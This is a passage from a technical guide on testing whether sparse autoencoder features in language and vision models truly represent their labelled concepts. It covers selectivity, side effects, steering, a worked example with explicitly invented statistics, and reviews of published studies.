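Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and expect it to be less useful in products than in research. That seems right, and it separates how useful steering is from what a feature represents, two questions that the AxBench debate tends to merge. If a prompt works better than a feature, a developer should use the prompt, but the feature could still represent its concept perfectly. Steering can also be useful without being evidence of what a feature means, as when steering with features active at the start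 of the prompt improved a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

### Leaving other concepts alone

The tester must also measure the concepts that should stay the same, such as tea for a coffee feature. The standard test of this kind is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other things with several known attributes. The tester runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the values of the features thought to encode the continent. The tester then runs the model on a prompt about Paris with those features set to their Tokyo values.

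| Prompt | Unchanged | Only the continent changes | Everything changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |

The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer switches to Tokyo's. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. RAVEL averages the two:

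$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

An intervention that did nothing would score 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, averaging 50%. One that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also average 50%. A report has to give both scores alongside the average, because an average near 50% could mean that the feature changes nothing or that it changes far too much.

Huang and colleagues tested an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 2 7B. They used groups of features rather than single ones, chosen by a classifier trained to read each attribute. The SAE scored 48.6% on entities and 46.8% on prompt wordings that were not used to choose the features. The best method, which learned its directions from such swaps, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. For all methods, changing a larger part of the activation generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

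All five supervised methods had trouble changing a city's country without changing its language, though they could separate language from continent. This side effect may come from the model rather than the feature. A city moved to Japan would normally become Japanese-speaking, so a tester who requires language to stay fixed may be asking for something the model cannot do. It is better to require only unrelated concepts to stay fixed and to report closely linked ones separately. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, reuses the city test for country, continent and language. Half of its prompts test the attribute that the intervention should change, so the benchmark can detect both too much change and too little.

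### Separate detection, joint effects

A feature that responds to only one concept may still change other concepts when it is manipulated. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences with four controlled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. Most SAE features responded to at most one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

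They then took the most influential feature for each value of a concept, clamped it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-probability of every value. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target $z_i$ by the sum of the changes in the values $z_j$ of other concepts:

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta \log p(z_j)|}.$$

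Across two models and three kinds of SAE, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33, except in one case where it was 0.62. The best single features scored much higher, up to 2.74.

The average selectivity scores make the interference look worse than it is because they divide the target's change by the sum of all the other changes. Suppose steering toward positive sentiment changes its log-probability by 1.2. The other three concepts have eight values between them, and if each changes by 0.6, the sum is 4.8 and the selectivity is 0.25, even though the target changed twice as much as any other value. This is still real interference, and it did not show up in the activation results.

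Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. They conclude that the features act on separate parts of the activation space, but that this doesn't make them selective. For example, if one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1, and another raises science by 3, steering both raises science by 4. The effects add up, but the first feature isn't selective because it changes science as well as sentiment.

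The sentences were very simple, and the probes measured the model's last layer rather than its text, so the size of the interference may differ in ordinary use. Regardless of that size, near misses in the activation test can't replace a selectivity test, so the tester also has to measure each neighboring concept in the output.

### Predicting side effects

Measuring side effects takes many runs per feature, so a forecast that takes less computation would help in choosing which features to test. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) bases its forecast on statistics available before any steering, such as how closely neighbors crowd a feature's decoder direction, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly the direction acts on the output tokens.

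Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. Stability is the average cosine between the effect on the logits in one context and the average effect over all contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. The rank correlations between predicted and measured values were moderate:

| Model | Stability | Collateral |
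|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The collateral column gives the count before division. A harder test ranked new features by how clean their effects were predicted to be, then steered the best and the worst on new text. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral. In Pythia, they were clearly better only on stability, and in Llama, only on collateral (0.21 against 0.28). In Gemma, they were no more stable and had only very slightly less collateral. This may be partly because Duan added each direction with a coefficient of 1 in every model. That disturbs Gemma much less than Llama, because Gemma's activation vectors are far longer.

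No single statistic was the best predictor in all four models, so a forecast has to be fitted again for each model and SAE. The collateral count also includes every change in a later feature as a side effect, even when the change is expected from the feature's label, as when a coffee feature activates later coffee features. The forecast can help a tester decide where to start, but it doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

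### Effects across contexts

A label like "coffee" suggests that a feature does the same thing wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues used their ablation measure, the change in the logits when a feature is removed, to check this in Gemma 2 2B, with up to 64 contexts per feature. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the agreement among $n$ contexts is the average cosine over all pairs:

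$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

A $C$ near 1 means the feature pushes the output in one direction everywhere. If $C$ is low, the effects may still have a simple structure, such as a few clusters or a low-dimensional space. When no such pattern fits, Hoang and colleagues call the effects diffuse or leave their shape undefined.

The comparison covers two groups of features in three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. The first kind uses a sparsity penalty, the second (TopK) keeps a fixed number of active features per token, and the third (Matryoshka) limits the number across a batch of tokens and nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones. "Value-like" features are tied to fixed information, here the country of a city in the RAVEL dataset. "Pointer-like" features are tied to operations whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying a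 word or applying a made-up rule. A feature counts as pointer-like if it was active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts for a task.

| Group | Features with enough data | One direction | Few dimensions | Diffuse or undefined | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, sparsity penalty | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 | 12 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 | 11 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 | 3 |
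| Pointer-like, all three | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features (about 0.2%) had effects that shared one direction. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of value-like features had effects that spanned a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of pointer-like features, and the two groups didn't overlap.

These numbers are weaker evidence against feature labels than they appear. The value-like group for the first SAE originally had 12,900 features, a fifth of the SAE's total, and they can hardly all represent countries. They were selected as a set that could jointly change the country in the model's answer, so many of them may be only loosely related to the country.

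Requiring effects to agree over the whole vocabulary is also stricter than the criterion. For example, ablating a "France" feature might always lower "France" by the same amount, but raise other countries in one prompt and other languages in another. Suppose the shared part of the effect has length 1, the part specific to each prompt has length 2, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the effects in any two prompts is then only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, even though the feature changes the concept in the same way every time.

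For the two-part criterion, the tester should measure consistency on the concept itself. The tester can report the average change together with the share of prompts on which the change has the predicted sign, because the average alone can hide reversals. If steering raises the log-odds of the concept by 2 on half the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other half, the average change is 0.5, but the prediction from the label is wrong on half the prompts.

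### Varied but sensible effects

A feature that represents an operation, such as translation, can't have the same effect on the output in every context. In one task from Hoang and colleagues, the prompt gives a few English words with their German translations and ends with a new English word. The right answer is "Apfel" after "apple" and "Stuhl" after "chair". If a feature helps the model translate, ablating it should lower the probability of a different word each time. Averaged over many prompts, the effect on any one word would be close to zero.

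A feature whose effect on the output depends on context should pass if the tester can state beforehand what the effect will be in each context. The concept is then an operation, such as translation, and the prediction is a rule, such as "ablating the feature makes the correct translation less likely". Without such a rule, almost any feature would pass.

To test the rule, the tester can measure how much ablation lowers the log-odds of the right answer on each prompt, then repeat the measurement with the right answers swapped between prompts. If the log-odds fall by an average of 2.0 for the right answers but only 0.1 for the swapped ones, the effect depends on what each prompt requires, which fits the label "translation". If both fall by 2.0, the feature probably promotes German nouns in general, and the label is wrong.

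The same reasoning applies to features for fixed information. Removing a "France" feature needs to make "France" less likely where France is the answer, but it doesn't matter which words take its place. A feature that promotes the concept in some contexts and suppresses it in others should fail unless the rule specifies which effect to expect in each context.

A feature can pass in this way and still be a poor tool for steering. Adding a fixed vector can't specify which word the model should copy or translate, so Hoang and colleagues suggest that interventions on such operations may have to adapt to the prompt.

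### Image models

Many vision models turn an image into vectors and produce no text or image in which to look for the concept. In *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), a separate decoder turns the altered vectors back into a picture. One bird feature was active on pale tails and could have represented the color, the pose or flight. Turning it up made the tail whiter. To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 predict which of two similar images activates a feature more. For one of the two vision models, accuracy on North American birds rose from 73.0% when GPT-5.6 was given images with high and low activation to 74.8% when it was also given the altered pictures. The pictures helped in seven of eight such comparisons. Turning a feature of a single image patch up or down moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4%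 of the time, so one altered picture is weak evidence.

The pictures show how a separate decoder renders the change, but not whether the vision model uses the feature. Testing that requires giving the model a task. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) suppressed features such as "sand" or "grass" and compared the labels that a segmentation model gave to each part of the scene before and after. The label for the suppressed material disappeared while the rest of the scene kept its labels, which is evidence that the manipulation affected the concept and did so selectively.

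## A complete test of one feature, with numbers

Feature 18/9463, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", is a good example to work through. Its published results look favorable, but they don't measure precision, recall or the size of its effect on the output. The example starts from those results, then uses invented numbers to show how a tester uses counts to decide whether the feature is interpretable.

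### What the published results show

Ronge and colleagues chose this feature because it had a clear meaning and a normal activation pattern. In all three languages they tried, it activated more strongly the closer a word was to coffee.

They then wrote 16 sentences, four for each grade of relatedness in Anthropic's rubric. Grade 0 included a sentence about quantum physics, grade 1 one about people meeting in bistros, grade 2 one about a macchiato, and grade 3 one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both the highest activation and the average non-zero activation rose with each grade.

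This is weaker evidence than it seems. The grade 2 sentences mention a latte, an espresso, a macchiato and a frappé, which most people would count as coffee. The grade 3 sentences contain more coffee words, so their maximum activation is more likely to be high. Leaving zeros out of the average also hides misses, because a feature active on one coffee word out of three can score as high as one active on all three.

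The steering results point the same way in both directions:

| Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | 1: a margarita; 2, 5 and 10: coffee; 20 and above: broken text |
| A part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil "is called" | "100% Arabica coffee" | −2: "100% natural", then vitamins and protein |
| "My ideal breakfast consists of" | Fruit and a cup of coffee | −1 to −20: no coffee |

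An effect that holds over a range of coefficients is more convincing than a single success. But at a coefficient of −2, three of the other four coffee features in the layer, including the "cup of" feature (18/7546), also removed the cup of coffee from the ideal breakfast. Without a random direction for comparison, it is unclear how easily that one mention disappears. The unsteered text also varies, although Ronge and colleagues report using the same seed throughout. They print two unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about recipes for mojitos and the other about memories of them.

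### Hypotheses and rules

In the fuller test, a token counts as an instance of coffee if it belongs to a word for the drink, the bean or coffee-making equipment. The feature counts as active whenever its activation is above zero, except on the start token. All the text comes from ordinary web pages.

Two rival hypotheses are that the feature responds to the letters "coff" and that it responds to any drink after "cup of". The published results already count against the simplest versions of both, because the feature is active on "Espresso" and the German "Kaffee", which don't contain "coff", and on "coffee" without "cup of". But it is also active on part of "Covfefe", a famous typo, and on part of "coffee" inside a string of nonsense. Spelling could therefore explain some of its activations, and the tester needs to measure how many.

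From here on, all results for this feature are invented. The tester writes 50 sentences for each case in which only one hypothesis predicts activation:

| Sentences with | Hypothesis that predicts activation | Active |
|---|---|---|
| "espresso" or "latte", without "cup of" | Coffee | 42 of 50 |
| "coffin" or "coffer" | The letters "coff" | 4 of 50 |
| "cup of tea" or "cup of cocoa" | Any drink after "cup of" | 9 of 50 |

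Coffee is clearly the best of the three explanations, although the feature sometimes responds to other drinks.

### Precision

The tester divides the feature's activations on ordinary text into three bands, and a judge checks 50 from each.

| Band | Share of all activations | Concept present | Contribution to precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 50 of 50 | 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.050 |
| Middling | 25% | 45 of 50 | 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 |
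| Weak | 70% | 30 of 50 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.420 |

The contributions add up to a precision of 69.5%, compared with 100% for the strong band alone.

For the margin of error, let $w_k$ be a band's share of the activations, $p_k$ the share with the concept and $n_k$ the number checked. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}} = \sqrt{0 + 0.00011 + 0.00235} \approx 0.050.$$

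The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 60% to 79%. The weak band accounts for 95% of the variance, so dividing the same 150 judgments into 10 strong, 30 middling and 110 weak would have reduced the margin from about ±10 percentage points to about ±7.

### Recall

The tester collects 200 instances of coffee without looking at the feature's activations. The feature is active on 160 of them, so its recall is 80%.

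The usual interval for a proportion, called the Wald interval, is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If the feature is active on all 50 of 50 instances, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the tester could be certain. In the simulations of Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already recommended Wilson's for small samples. With $\hat p$ for the measured share, $n$ for the number of instances and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

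$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval is 0.794 ± 0.055, or 74% to 85%, for 160 of 200, and 93% to 100% for 50 of 50. Wald and Wilson intervals also differ at less extreme values. For a recall of 88% on 30 instances, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wald interval of 76% to almost 100% and a Wilson interval of 72% to 96%.

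Both formulas assume that the instances are independent. If the 200 instances came from 40 articles, five from each, the feature might do well on some articles and badly on others. With a correlation of 0.3 between instances from the same article, the 200 instances would carry only as much information as $200/(1 + 4 \times 0.3) \approx 91$ independent ones, and the interval would widen to 71–87%. Taking one instance per article avoids the problem.

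### Turning the feature up and ablating it

The tester amplifies the feature on 100 neutral prompts, such as "The museum opens at", and ablates it on 100 prompts that call for a mention of coffee and activate the feature. The model writes one continuation per prompt and setting, and a judge who doesn't know the setting counts the continuations that mention coffee. The control for amplification is a random direction of the same size, and the control for ablation is an unrelated feature that is equally active.

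| Test | No intervention | Coffee feature | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification on neutral prompts | 4 | 61 | 6 |
| Ablation on prompts that call for coffee | 83 | 71 | 82 |

Compared with the control, amplification adds 61 − 6 = 55 percentage points, and ablation removes 82 − 71 = 11. The control results are close to those without intervention, so general disruption explains little of either effect.

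Because each prompt appears in both settings, the tester should compare the outcomes prompt by prompt. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the run with the coffee feature changed mentions coffee, and $c$ the number on which only the control run does. Then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For amplification, suppose $b = 56$ and $c = 1$. The standard error is 5.2 points, and the interval for the increase runs from 45 to 65 points. For ablation, suppose $b = 5$ and $c = 16$. The standard error is 4.4 points, and the interval for the decrease runs from 2 to 20 points.

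The totals alone don't determine these intervals. With $b = 15$ and $c = 26$, the ablation totals would still be 71 and 82, but the interval would run from a decrease of 23 points to an increase of 1. Detecting smaller effects takes more prompts. If about a fifth of prompts give different results in the two runs, a test needs roughly 130 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 11 points, and about 650 for a drop of 5.

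If the judge is a language model, its errors can create an effect or hide one. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against running tests directly on such a judge's scores, even when it agrees well with people. Arawjo recommends having people score a random subset and using the differences between their scores and the judge's to correct the judge's average. Suppose people check 40 of the steered texts and find that the judge wrongly counted coffee in two of them. The correction is −2/40, or −5 points, which lowers the 61% to 56%. If the judge made no mistakes on the control texts, the effect of amplification falls from 55 points to 50. Errors equally common in the steered and control texts would largely cancel out. The small human sample adds uncertainty, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human scores.

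### Checking that the test can detect an effect

The weak ablation result could mean that the model hardly depends on this feature, perhaps because the other coffee features can replace it. It could also mean that the test is insensitive.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why a single failed intervention isn't enough to reject a feature. It covers 405 SAE features, each strongly associated with a particular next token, from two small Pythia models. A feature passed the ablation test if removing it harmed predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions. In this test, 45% of the features passed, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity. In a second test, which activated the features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed. Overall, 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

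The same experiments included a positive control, an intervention that ought to work. The researchers removed the direction along which the associated token's score changes fastest. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model. In the larger model, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature's failure in that model is hard to interpret.

The coffee test needs a similar check. If removing the direction that most directly raises the score of "coffee" also left about 80 of the 100 continuations mentioning coffee, we could learn little about the feature from the small drop after ablating it.

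### The verdict at different pass marks

A measure passes if its whole interval is above the pass mark and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided. A real test would fix one set of marks beforehand, but comparing three sets shows how much the results depend on the choice of marks.

| Measure | Result | Lenient mark | Middle mark | Strict mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
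| Precision | 60% to 79% | 50%: pass | 70%: undecided | 90%: fail |
| Recall | 74% to 85% | 50%: pass | 70%: pass | 90%: fail |
| Increase under amplification | 45 to 65 points | 10: pass | 30: pass | 50: undecided |
| Decrease under ablation | 2 to 20 points | 0: pass | 10: undecided | 30: fail |

With the middle marks, the activation part is undecided because the interval for precision includes 70%. Judging more weak activations would narrow the interval, but if the true precision is very close to 70%, no practical number of judgments will settle the question.

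The feature passes the manipulation part of the test on amplification. This meets the criterion as Ronge and colleagues word it, but falls far short of Freiesleben's addition example, because 71 of the 100 continuations still mention coffee after ablation.

A graded verdict would be that the feature detects coffee fairly well and is an effective way to introduce coffee into the output, but that the model depends on the feature only slightly. This is more useful than a single "pass", because someone who wants to steer the model and someone who wants to detect a concept need different parts of the verdict.

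Ignoring weak activations would raise precision to (0.050 + 0.225)/0.30, or about 92%. But if 70 of the 160 hits were weak activations, recall would fall from 80% to 45%.

### What each outcome allows one to say

| Activation | Manipulation | What one may say of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | It meets the two-part criterion for coffee, on the kinds of text and with the interventions tested |
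| Pass | Not shown | It detects coffee, but nobody should rely on it to control what the model writes |
| Not shown | Pass | It can change how much the model writes about coffee, but its activity is not good evidence that a text is about coffee |
| Not shown | Not shown | The test doesn't support the label, though the feature may stand for something else |

"Not shown" covers both failed and undecided results, and a report should specify which it was.

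Passing the activation test does not show that a feature would pass the manipulation test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation evidence does not in general determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. Ordinary text shows how the output changes only along the combinations of activations that occur in it, but an intervention can move the model in a direction that never occurs there. Two models could therefore give identical results on all the observed text and respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

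One of Guo and colleagues' examples uses Gemma 2 9B and the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first on activation evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They selected this example after seeing the results, but the broader pattern is similar. Across four models, predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had an effect. Predictions from activations had the right sign for only 17% to 35%, partly because they used only the last token and so predicted no change for features inactive there. Gradients take little compute and can help decide which features to ablate, but the ablations are still needed.

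### Screening many features

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the feature before seeing the data. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights, where several components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% level.

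If none of the 32,768 features in a Llama Scope layer had anything to do with coffee, about 1,640 of them would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass.

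Suppose the tester ablates all five coffee features in layer 18. For feature 18/9463, 21 prompts gave different results in the two runs, and they split 16 to 5. If ablation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.7% of the time (p = 0.027). To apply Benjamini–Hochberg, the tester sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and passes the features with the $k$ smallest p-values.

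| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 (18/9463) | 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Three features, including 18/9463, pass with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only one passes with Bonferroni. The amplification result would pass with either correction even if the tester had screened the whole layer, because a split of 56 to 1 has a p-value below one in a trillion.

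*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) screens the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small model for a link to sentiment, by comparing each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link to sentiment of its own. The screening selected 129 features with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, or about 13 on average. This guarantee depends on modeling the activations with a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for features that are often exactly zero. Failing to detect a link for the other 75% doesn't show that there is none, though Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. The screening tests only activation, not whether manipulating a feature changes the output.

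The simplest protection is to choose a feature using one set of texts and test it on another. If only that feature is tested on the second set, its result there needs no correction for the screening.

Corrections for multiple tests don't help when a real pattern has a trivial cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. That network still receives a different vector for each token, so an SAE trained on it could contain a feature that detects the word "coffee". If that feature matched the precision and recall of the trained model's feature, the activation result would not be evidence that the trained model had learned anything about coffee.

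### What to report

- The model, layer, SAE and feature number, how the tester chose the feature, and how many others the tester examined.
- The rule for the concept, the rival hypotheses and the pass marks, with the date on which the tester fixed them.
- The kind of text, the activation threshold and the treatment of the start token.
- Precision for each band and overall, with the number of judgments and an interval.
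- Recall for each kind of instance, with the source of the instances and an interval.
- The exact formula for each intervention, its size relative to the model's activations, and the tokens it changed.
- Results without intervention, with the feature changed and with the control, including how many prompts differed in each direction.
- Who or what judged the texts, how often people disagreed with the judge in each setting, and how much of the text was broken.
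- The result of the positive control, and any correction for multiple tests.
- A separate verdict for activation, amplification and ablation, and a random sample of the outputs, including failures.

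## How features have fared under both tests

A few studies have scored many features on both activation and effect. They are less strict than the coffee example because they replace the written rule and the blind judge with scores a computer can calculate in bulk. How their results relate to the criterion therefore depends on what each score measures.

### Activating words and promoted words

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) randomly sampled 100 features from every layer of two models, for a total of 2,600 from Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they used VocabProj's calculation to list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. Both of their scores use this list.

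For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the most activating token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens and $L$ is the list of 20, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the feature up strongly. They then took whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next token. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

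$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The first factor is almost 1 for a token near the top of the ranking, and $P$ is usually close to zero without steering. So the output score is roughly the probability of one token from the list under steering.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the opposite pattern, and those in between scored low on both. When Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, most features lay close to one of the axes, and only a few scored high on both.

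Some features score high on one test and near zero on the other. A feature in layer 8 activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. Under strong steering, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

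The study shows that the words that activate a feature are rarely the words it promotes. This does not imply that features rarely meet the two-part criterion. A feature that is active on the word before "hair" has an input score of zero because the activating tokens are other words, but it could still pass the activation part for the concept "the next word is 'hair'". A feature that activates on "espresso" and "latte" but promotes "cup" and "beans" would also score zero, although both sets of words concern coffee.

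A feature can also fail despite high input and output scores. Feature 18/6820 has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The output score counts "lenses" because it is also on the list, but a judge looking for the concept of contact would not. Another high-scoring feature activates on forms of "have", and steering with it made the model write "been". These features seem to detect a word and promote what usually follows it, so "contact" and "have" are poor labels for their effect on the output.

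### Selecting features by their effect

Arad and colleagues asked whether features with high output scores steer better. They had the models continue 50 openings by up to 20 tokens and counted how many tokens in each continuation came from the feature's list. Continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. About 60% of the features scored below 0.01, so most features hardly promote even the tokens on their own lists.

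This test is partly circular, since the same 20 tokens define the output score and the measure of success. A second test avoids the problem by using the concepts and judging scheme of AxBench, with features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without selection, in the new runs | 0.293 | 0.387 |
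| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing the third row with the first. Within their own runs, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. In layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench's figure came before any selection. They suggest that the difference before selection may come from the sample of instructions or from an unstable judge.

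Selection also drops some concepts, so the averages for selected features cover only the concepts whose features were kept, while the figures for prompting cover all of them. Selection doesn't help a developer who wants to steer toward a dropped concept. The result is still useful for testing labels, because some of AxBench's poor scores came from features that have little effect on the output, and a single run of the model is enough to find them.

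### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a feature's label which passages activate that feature. They also gave each SAE a steering score, averaged over 100 of its features on AxBench's scale.

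To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. So in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better. The relation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative in those with 520 or 820, though each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs.

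Because the study compares averages, it can't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE also steer better. An SAE could score well on both averages even if the features that are easy to label are not the ones that steer well.

Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j,$$

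where the sum runs over the $k$ most likely next tokens. A large change in either direction means that the feature makes the model's prediction much sharper or much flatter. This measure ignores which tokens become more likely, so it has no connection with the label. Selecting by it nevertheless raised the average steering score on all three models:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
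|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score. The averages in the table imply improvements of only 13% to 41%, so the larger figure presumably comes from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs. For each SAE, they also kept whichever group of features steered best, which probably overstates the method's benefit slightly.

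They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the best steering features, where the correlation was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. But this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not the score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.35. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, yet its gain is 75%, compared with 150% for the other. The correlation shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but it leaves open whether they still steer better afterwards.

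### Four scores for a label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, came closer to running both parts of the test on a random sample. They took 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, labeled them from their most activating examples and had GPT-4o mini judge each label on four measures:

- Clarity compares the feature's activation on passages written to fit the label with its activation on random ordinary text.
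- Responsiveness compares ordinary passages that clearly contain the concept with ordinary passages that don't.
- Purity uses the same ordinary passages and falls when passages without the concept also activate the feature strongly.
- Faithfulness is the largest increase in concept-related continuations that manipulating the feature can produce.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, $|2q-1|$, where $q$ is the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept activates the feature more than the passage without it. If ties count as half and the feature is inactive on all the ordinary text, clarity equals the feature's recall on the written passages. Purity is the average precision over all thresholds.

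For faithfulness, let $R_0$ be the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{max}$ the highest share at any strength. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

A rise from 5% to 24% gives 0.19/0.95 = 0.20.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
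| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
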